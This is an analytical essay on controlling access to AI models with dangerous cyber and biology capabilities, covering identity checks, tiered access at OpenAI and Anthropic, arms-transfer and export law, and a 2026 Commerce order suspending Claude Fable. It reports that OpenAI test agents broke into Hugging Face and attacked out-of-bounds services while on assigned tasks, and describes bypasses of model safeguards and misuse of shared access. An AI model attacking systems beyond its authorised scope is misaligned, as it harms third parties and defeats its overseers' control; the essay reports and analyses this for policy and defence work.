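The evidence on how much crime know-your-customer (KYC) checks stop is discouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized and froze less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably around 0.2%. That figure leaves out money that criminals never tried to bank because they expected questions, so we can't use it to estimate how much worse things would be without KYC. But it gives no reason to expect identity checks to catch most determined criminals.

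Identity checks are particularly weak for companies. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, posing as consultants who wanted to stay anonymous. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. A thief with a shell company can give an AI developer a genuine registration number. Anthropic requires small testing firms without stronger credentials to have been registered for at least a year, but people sell companies they registered years ago and left unused.

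Banks also cannot infer a customer's purpose from the customer's identity. Several of the September 11 hijackers opened American bank accounts in their own names with their own passports. Their transactions looked ordinary, and the 9/11 Commission's staff did not fault the banks for failing to report them.

Meanwhile, the checks keep out people who have done nothing wrong. The World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2017* counted 1.7 billion adults without an account, and about a fifth of them gave a lack of documents as a reason. An AI developer that copies the banks' requirements would probably turn away some of the same people.

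### Weapons that check their user

Some weapons have identity checks built in. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies, where a rogue officer or an ally's troops might have seized one. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

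The lock checks a code, not the identity of the person entering it, much as an API checks a key. Its strength is that the crew does not normally hold the code. Someone higher up judges the purpose of each use and releases the code when ordering it. Anthropic similarly requires someone with authority to approve every test in advance, but the approval comes from the customer's side and the model will run without it.

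Users who want quick access may also undermine a lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set a similar lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this.

Personalised guns, which fire only for an authorised user, are closer to a verified AI account. The Armatix iP1 pistol was designed to fire only near a special radio watch, but in 2017 a hacker showed that inexpensive magnets held against the gun could make it fire without the watch. Newer designs read a fingerprint or a face instead. They might prevent a child who finds the gun or a burglar who steals it from firing it, but the registered owner can still shoot anyone. Similarly, a verified engineer can still misuse an AI, although its developer, unlike a gunmaker, can monitor use after the sale.

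### Privacy, gatekeeping and people without credentials

Collecting passports creates a new target for thieves. Anthropic leaves ID images and selfies with Persona, a verification company, and views them there when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train models on this data and shares it beyond Persona only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. Those limits are sensible, but they don't protect the data if Persona is breached. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that attackers who breached a support contractor might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users. Some security researchers also have good reason to work under a pseudonym, because governments or companies might retaliate against them.

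Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that identity checks may make services harder to use and push some users elsewhere. If most of the users who leave are honest, the developer loses customers and defenders lose a tool, with little gain in safety.

Restricting access can also leave important software unprotected. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls it sensible to give the largest vendors early access, since they can patch their products before attackers catch up. But medical device firmware, industrial controls and regional banking software are less familiar to the model and its developer. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise, so the essay recommends giving academics and specialists broader, structured access.

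Independent researchers can apply for the defensive tier of Anthropic's programme, but only organisations can apply for the tiers that cover offensive testing. Even with 20 years' experience, a freelance tester does not qualify for those tiers without an eligible organisation. Two colleagues who founded a firm last spring would also have to wait, unless the firm already has an accreditation or a credit for finding a flaw.

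OpenAI responds to the charge of gatekeeping by using "clear, objective criteria" and automating the checks over time. It does not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Published criteria make favouritism harder and let rejected applicants see what is missing. Automation also saves time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its defensive tier within two days, compared with two weeks or more for offensive testing, where demand is causing delays.

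But an objective rule can still be unfair. A certificate is easy to verify, but it costs money, and a talented researcher may never have needed one. Attackers can also learn from published criteria what to forge. Software can compare a face with a passport much more reliably than it can judge whether a new firm has reported its test results honestly, so applicants with the least conventional records most need a person to review their case.

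Rejected applicants can keep using Anthropic's public models and apply again after seven days, which gives honest people another chance and slows down an attacker who keeps trying. Wybitul proposes that developers ask for proof of identity only for requests they would otherwise refuse, so most users would never have to provide it.

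## Giving vetted users more capability

Once a user passes an identity check, the developer must still decide what to unlock. Developers mostly do this through tiered access, which gives different groups of users different capabilities or safeguards. The same underlying model runs behind several sets of safeguards, and each account's tier determines which set applies. When the hospital's engineer asks for an exploit, the service applies the safeguards for the engineer's tier. The thief can send the same words from an ordinary account and get a different answer. A classifier that reads only the text could not tell the two requests apart.

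### What changes between tiers

The simplest change is to loosen a classifier for approved accounts. The model's weights stay the same, so the developer can do this for one subject at a time and reverse it if a user abuses the access. But the model may still refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

A developer can also train a more permissive variant, which refuses less and may be better at the work. The developer then has another set of weights to test and guard, and anyone who steals access to the variant has a model that needs little or no jailbreaking.

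If a developer releases a model only to a chosen group, outsiders can't jailbreak it, but it also can't help them with letters and spreadsheets. OpenAI and Anthropic have each used more than one of these methods.

### One request at OpenAI's levels

In May 2026, OpenAI described three levels of access. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could join Trusted Access for Cyber, where the classifiers were less likely to block tasks such as analysing malware and checking that a patch works. A smaller group, subject to stronger verification and account controls, could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive variant for authorised attacks on systems.

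OpenAI published the results of giving the same request to its service at the first two levels of access. The request was for a proof of concept (a small program that demonstrates a flaw) for a serious vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The vulnerability had been public since December 2025. At the default level, either the service flagged the request and pointed the user to the vetting programme, or the model declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner that finds affected versions. For the vetted user, the model wrote the exploit, along with instructions and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it against.

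This is close to the hospital engineer's request. The scanner might be enough to find machines that still need the fix, but an exploit can also confirm that the fix works. OpenAI chose a fairly easy case, though, because the flaw had been public for five months. A thief would probably have gained less from this exploit than from one for an unannounced flaw.

Even for vetted users, OpenAI continued to block credential theft, malware deployment, attacks on third parties' systems and techniques for staying hidden inside a network. Running the exploit against a live target required GPT-5.5-Cyber.

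OpenAI had trained that model mainly to be more permissive. It was not much more capable than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not expect it to do better on every cybersecurity test. Much of what the top level offered was therefore fewer refusals on tasks that the public model was already able to do.

### The tiers for GPT-6

OpenAI reorganised the levels in August under its Daybreak security programme. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for their work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research and testing. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures for how often the models completed a set of security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

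The test probably consisted of the higher-risk work that OpenAI reserves for Red, although TechRadar describes the requests as ones that defenders usually make. Blue is supposed to support the discovery of vulnerabilities, and a Blue customer whom the model refused 98% of the time would soon leave. If the test did consist of Red work, nearly all the extra access to that work comes from admission to Red rather than Blue.

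On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, to a select group of Red customers. All Red customers were to get access over the following weeks. By default, their API requests must come from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also letting more organisations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Blue.

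The variant now seems somewhat more skilled, as well as less likely to refuse requests. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI found the variant better than Astra at most cyber tasks, while the security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks. OpenAI gives both models its highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical".

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorised. In July, agents in the company's test environments had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI now tests models by giving them a hard assignment in an environment with services that are easy to hack but out of bounds. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an out-of-bounds service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions,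 OpenAI saw no violations.

Those figures measure target discrimination, and vetting users does little to improve it. The user in July was OpenAI itself, so no identity check would have prevented the break-in. Even at a rate of 0.07%, a customer who ran 10,000 similar tasks without the instructions could expect about seven attacks on machines that nobody had agreed to test.

### Fable for everyone, Mythos for a few

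In April, only the roughly 50 initial partners in Project Glasswing could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some were large technology companies, according to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

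In the same announcement, Anthropic said it could not yet release such a model to the public because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the necessary safeguards. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company had gone from giving a handful of organisations access to giving it to everyone.

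Separating the strength of safeguards from their precision makes the two announcements easier to reconcile. Anthropic had written that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were strong in Anthropic's tests but very imprecise, and the company accepted many false positives so that it could release the model sooner.

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic set permissions separately for each subject. Glasswing partners got a version without the cyber safeguards, while selected biologists were to get one with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones. Someone who steals a biologist's login therefore can't use it to get exploits, as they could if Anthropic gave all trusted users the same permissions.

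In August, the company also began giving customers the model's results without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Claude Security, a product for business customers, can use Mythos to scan a customer's code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. This is much safer than direct access, but the results are still dual use, since a list of flaws would also help an attacker. The arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

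Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) merged Glasswing with the company's older vetting programme in October. The new programme has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
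| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

All three tiers include the same models, so they differ only in their safeguards. Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data even in that tier. An organisation can have access to more than one tier and give each team only the access its work requires.

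The hospital engineer, who wants one exploit to see which machines still need a patch, could plausibly fall under either Defense Access or Red Team Access. Defense Access is open to regional hospitals and covers validating vulnerabilities, but exploit development is part of Red Team Access, which is for teams whose core work is offensive.

Anthropic tested the boundaries between tiers with CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks with several stages. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that the safeguards on the public model blocked the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. The test shows that the tiers block different things, but it doesn't measure whether Anthropic has put the right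 people in each tier. In Red Team Access, choosing the right users is nearly all the protection there is against someone who wants to carry out such an attack.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again as one underlying model. Anthropic said at the launch that organisations can apply for Mythos through separate cybersecurity and life sciences programmes. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also reports a score of 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, a public model, when tested without safeguards. Only safeguards therefore keep the public from using a model that is stronger on this test than September's restricted Mythos 5.1. This makes the name "Mythos" a poor guide to the capability an attacker could get by jailbreaking a public model.

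Tiers also let Anthropic offer a new model to vetted organisations first, as it did in April, if it ever judges the model's safeguards too weak for the public. It wouldn't have to choose between releasing the model to everyone and shelving it.

### Wide access or a head start

OpenAI and Anthropic initially differed considerably on how many people to admit. In April, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations outside its launch group, while OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios.

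The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic was restricting a new and much stronger model, while most of OpenAI's thousands of users got an existing model with looser safeguards. OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its permissive variant at the time, to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

Anthropic argued that limiting access to a small group gave defenders a head start. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wanted the owners of the most important software to fix its flaws first. If attackers would soon have similar tools, a leak in the first month would be far more damaging than one in the tenth. A smaller group also has fewer people who might share their access, as someone working for a contractor did with Mythos Preview.

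But limiting access to a small group leaves most defenders waiting. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 or so partners were at most about 0.1% of them. Large companies could scan their own products, but a small water utility could only hope its suppliers were partners.

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts the need for restrictions but worries about the volunteers who maintain open-source software. They can't afford the compliance contracts that large firms can, yet they are left to deal with the flaws the new tools find in code those firms depend on. A head start for the firms doesn't help much if their products contain a library that nobody has had time to repair.

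Both developers have tried to address this. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for Defense Access, offers open-source projects free scans, and has set up a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help secure them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. But credits pay for computing, and a volunteer with 200 new bug reports may need time more than computing.

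The companies' strategies had moved closer together by November. Anthropic now accepts applications from individuals for its lowest tier, and OpenAI has limited its strongest cyber model to a selected few. Google falls somewhere in between. Its Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders the Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. All three companies now seem to agree that fewer people should have access to more permissive models, though they still differ over how quickly to widen access at each level.

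OpenAI also extends access through other companies. Approved partners in its Daybreak programme can build its cyber models into products and services for their clients. This reaches small organisations that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI must rely on its partners' knowledge of their clients.

### What vetted defenders have found

Defenders have used these models to find many vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported more than 10,000 serious ones after the first few weeks. By the end of July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all severities, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). People have rated more than 33,000 of the programme's findings critical or high in severity. The total comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact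 is at least five times higher.

OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The researchers also developed working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers. That is more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

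Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck examined a public ledger in which Anthropic tracks its disclosures. Of Anthropic's 26,153 reported findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger and only 202 were marked as fixed. In the separate partner survey, fewer than half the respondents disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic seems to accept the general point. When it announced a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

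The backlog weakens the case for a head start, because finding a flaw gives defenders little protection if nobody has repaired it when attackers obtain the same tools. It also weakens the simplest case for wider access, since another thousand people looking for flaws would mainly make the backlog longer. It would be better to give new places to people who can repair the code, and to expand products that return a tested patch.

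Attackers have exploited few of these flaws so far. In September, Garrity found two confirmed cases among 300 vulnerabilities that Anthropic or Glasswing had discovered. VulnCheck found roughly the same rate for vulnerabilities in general, so the low rate can't be credited to the access tiers. Attackers leave most flaws alone because they can neither reach them nor profit from them.

It is harder to measure how often vetted users misuse their access. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April was a failure of access control, not an approved defender turning to crime. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access from members who break its rules, but its guide to the programme doesn't give the number of removals. That number would be useful, especially if Anthropic counted criminals separately from customers who had only exceeded their permissions.

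### Biology

Biologists want access to the same abilities that worry developers most. Anthropic's protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 sped up parts of their drug design work about tenfold, and nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong candidates. In another test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect shell assembly in a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

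The public version therefore still routes some biology questions to a weaker model, as IntuitionLabs describes, and researchers who need more capability have to apply to the life sciences programme. Anthropic originally planned to admit a small number of researchers from a variety of organisations, so some university laboratories and drug companies would get access but most would not.

The head-start argument is weaker in biology. A software company that learns of a flaw can send a patch to millions of computers within days, but a laboratory that learns how a virus might evade immunity has no comparable fix. Early access mainly speeds up work on medicines and basic research. Those benefits are large, but they do little to offset the harm if the wrong person gets access, so it is reasonable to demand more of applicants in biology than in most security work.

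Managed access applies the same idea to specialised biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins or predict the effects of mutations. The developer keeps the tool on a server, decides which laboratories may use its riskier functions, and records what they do. Wybitul's proposal to ask for verification only when a model would otherwise refuse would suit a general-purpose chatbot, which receives many harmless questions. It suits a specialised tool less well, because the dangerous input may be a string of letters representing a protein, with no text to suggest why the user wants the answer.

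Managed access is also hard for small academic teams to run. OpenAI can pay staff to examine a laboratory's biosafety controls, whereas a group of four researchers may have released its tool as a free download to accompany a paper. A shared service that vets scientists once for many tools would save everyone work, but if it approved the wrong person, that person would gain access to all of them. Access tiers on general-purpose models will also achieve less if anyone can get a specialised tool with similar abilities. General-purpose models can now do some of the specialised work, so leaving them open to anyone would likewise weaken restrictions on specialised tools.

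### Trust inside each tier

Tiers let a developer replace one decision about each user with several smaller ones. The earlier example shows how much this can help. Of the 10,000 applicants, 1,000 were attackers, and the first check admitted 8,100 genuine users and 50 attackers. Suppose everyone admitted gets defensive tools, and 500 of the genuine users also apply for offensive ones. All 50 attackers apply too, because they came for those tools. If a stricter second check passes 80% of the genuine applicants and 10% of the attackers, the upper tier contains 400 genuine users and five attackers.

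If an attacker can do one unit of harm with the defensive tools and 20 with the offensive ones, giving the offensive tools to everyone who passed the first check would allow 1,000 units of harm. Two tiers would reduce the total to 145, with 45 from the attackers left in the lower tier and 100 from the five in the upper one. However, 100 genuine testers wouldn't get the tools they need.

However, attackers make up about 1.2% of the upper tier, compared with 0.6% of everyone who passed the first check. Their share is higher despite the stricter checks because they are much more eager than other customers to join. A developer could be making a serious mistake if it monitors upper-tier customers less closely because they have passed more checks.

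The safeguards also don't distinguish between members of the same tier who ask for work that the tier permits. In Anthropic's test, Red Team Access blocked nothing, and it would presumably have given the same help to a member who meant to carry out the attack for real. The engineer who plans to rob a former employer could join an approved testing team and get the same help as an honest colleague. Monitoring may catch this later, but the safeguards would not block work that the tier permits.

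Anthropic's limits on user numbers help each organisation more than they help the tier as a whole. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing their access, as assumed earlier, a team of 75 probably contains nobody who does. But if 100 organisations each filled their 75 places in Red Team Access, the tier would have 7,500 members, and at least one of them would almost certainly share their access.

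## Legal controls on who may receive arms and models

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own access tiers, but governments have long used rules on sales, exports and other transfers to control who may receive dangerous goods. These rules are separate from the ban on indiscriminate weapons. An accurate rifle complies with that ban whoever holds it, but a government that ships such rifles to a militia planning a massacre may still break the law, because transfer rules take the recipient into account.

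### The Arms Trade Treaty

The main global agreement is *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), which covers eight categories of conventional arms, from battle tanks to small arms. It binds states, not manufacturers. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

Article 6 prohibits a state outright from authorising a transfer that would breach a UN arms embargo or the state's other treaty obligations. It also prohibits a transfer if the state knows, when authorising it, that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or other war crimes. Knowledge is a demanding standard, and suspicion alone probably does not meet it.

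If Article 6 allows an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms would undermine peace and whether someone "could" use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism or organised crime. The state then considers ways to reduce the danger, such as a joint programme with the importing state. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so two governments can reach different answers from the same evidence. But the assessment covers far more misuse than a weapons review, which covers only normal or expected use. This is possible because the exporter knows which army or police force is asking and can check its record.

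Article 11 concerns diversion, in which arms reach someone other than the approved recipient. A police force that buys rifles lawfully and sells half of them to a gang has diverted them. Exporting states must assess this risk beforehand, and may examine the parties, ask for certificates or refuse the sale. If they discover a diversion later, they must respond, for example by warning other states. Developers have the same problem with access to models, as when members of an online forum used Mythos Preview through a contractor's permissions.

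A developer could ask similar questions about the hospital engineer: whether it knows of a planned crime, how likely a crime is, and who else might end up with the exploit. But it is much less able to answer them, because an exporting state considers one shipment to one named buyer, with help from diplomats and intelligence agencies, while a developer may have millions of customers whom it knows only by their email addresses.

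### How dual-use export control works

Many goods that help build weapons also have peaceful uses, and states control their export separately from that of arms. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to export a vacuum pump. It first checks whether the pump is on the control list, which gives each type of controlled item a classification number. If the pump is listed, the company may need a licence, depending on the destination. Even if it isn't listed, the company has to consider who will use the pump and for what. Catch-all clauses require a licence for unlisted goods when the end use or end user is dangerous enough, such as a nuclear weapons programme or the military intelligence service of certain countries.

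BIS can also notify a company by letter that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once and are usually secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

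An export can happen without anything leaving the country. If the Ohio company shows controlled blueprints to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law may treat that as a "deemed export" to India. The rule applies to people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so it does not cover an Indian engineer with a green card.

Inspectors can visit the buyer's factory and count the pumps, but the R Street Institute points out that a model running in the cloud has no inventory or site to inspect. Its developer also usually does not ask users for their nationality.

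### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. A presidential order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for showing new models to the government and expressly avoided a licensing regime.

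Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every leading model were a concern, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

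On 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to require a licence before any transfer of Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to a Bloomberg story republished by News Times (2026). The requirement covered transfers to Anthropic's foreign employees.

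Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June, but on 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", and that Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use the model again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

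| From | Customers who could use Fable 5 | Customers who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Vetted partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks on readmitting other partners |

### The argument over the bypass

The government's stated concern was national security. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Fortune (2026) relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had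 already used the bypass, though the basis for their suspicion was unclear.

Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of recipients. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

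Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, every leading developer would have to stop releasing anything.

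Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June. They argued that any model that writes secure code must be able to judge whether code is secure, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Stamos told Axios, for *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that the worrying capability was writing a proof of concept for a flaw, which can guide an intruder but also helps a security team understand what to fix. Such a proof of concept is much the same as the exploit the hospital engineer wants.

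Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, complained on his blog that some of the letter's signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat, according to SC Media. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Anthropic had a similar difficulty because it had spent two months explaining why Mythos was too dangerous for the public. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

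On the public evidence, Anthropic had the stronger technical argument, because a bypass gives users little extra capability if weaker models can do the same work without one. The Commerce Department's own AI testers later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. The government's best argument is about timing. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends a fast, sweeping suspension as the cautious choice when officials believe that foreigners may be getting dangerous capabilities, since they can examine the technical merits afterwards. This could justify stopping access for a few days. Unless the government had evidence it has not disclosed, the argument is less convincing for 18 days, because testers could have given the same prompts to other models in an afternoon.

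### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a catch-all clause on military intelligence. The letter didn't mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Lawyers doubted that either provision gave him the authority he claimed.

Export law most clearly covers a model's weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the actual technology. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer sends a prompt, so a control on them alone would mainly affect the company's foreign engineers, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

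The government therefore had to treat access itself as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, advising that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and that BIS has said potential access is not enough.

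Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to a vast number of questions. The essay argues that engineers can likewise laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version.

Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that would fit exploit requests better. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer might itself be controlled if it helps someone build a cyber weapon, but not if it translates a letter. But Lutnick restricted the whole model, so Commerce would have had to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to keep the dangerous answers from foreigners, which is a disputed question of fact.

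The order was also much broader than the catch-all clause it relied on. The clause concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered every foreign person in the world, including a nurse in Leeds and a Canadian accountant in Chicago. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using the clause against all foreign persons.

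Opinions on the order's overall legality ranged from "plausible" (Rozenshtein) to "very shaky legal ground" (Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI). Four House members, two from each party, asked for the order's legal and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Their questions included whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the statute requires for emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He also said the order rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

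No court ruled on the matter. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned.

### What nationality reveals about intent

Even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users as the order required, doing so would have been a poor way to stop cybercrime, since the hospital's engineer might be in the country on a work visa and the thief might be a citizen.

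Suppose that a model has ten million users, of whom 1,000 are attackers, and that 90% of the attackers and 80% of everyone else are foreign persons under American law. Barring foreign persons would stop 900 attackers and about eight million legitimate users, or nearly 8,900 for each attacker stopped. The other 100 attackers would keep their access. Learning that a user is foreign would raise the odds of that user being an attacker by only an eighth.

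Export controls, though, are meant to keep certain capabilities from rival states. Nationality is more relevant to that purpose, but still not very reliable. Anthropic was already trying to keep foreign adversaries out, and a foreign intelligence service can set up an American company or pay an American to forward the model's answers. The R Street Institute notes that nothing in the order prevented this forwarding.

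The government moved away from nationality as the test for access within two weeks. Under the letter of 26 June, a foreign employee of an approved organisation could use Mythos, but an American whose employer was not on the list could not. This is closer to the Arms Trade Treaty, under which a state assesses the particular recipient and the risk of diversion. On 30 June, Commerce restored access for everyone after Anthropic had retrained a classifier that screens requests regardless of who sent them.

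Like any blanket refusal, the shutdown did not discriminate between users. Nationality is much easier to establish than intent, because it is officially recorded and most people can prove it with a document. Anthropic's system could not distinguish users even by nationality, because the company had never collected that information.

### Would identity checks change the result?

Anthropic now verifies the organisations and individuals in its cybersecurity programme, so a second order of this kind might not cut off everyone. American employers must already check whether new staff may work in the country, so a hospital with an approved testing team of up to 75 people could probably tell Anthropic within days which of them are citizens or permanent residents, but it could not do so in 90 minutes unless it had already prepared a list.

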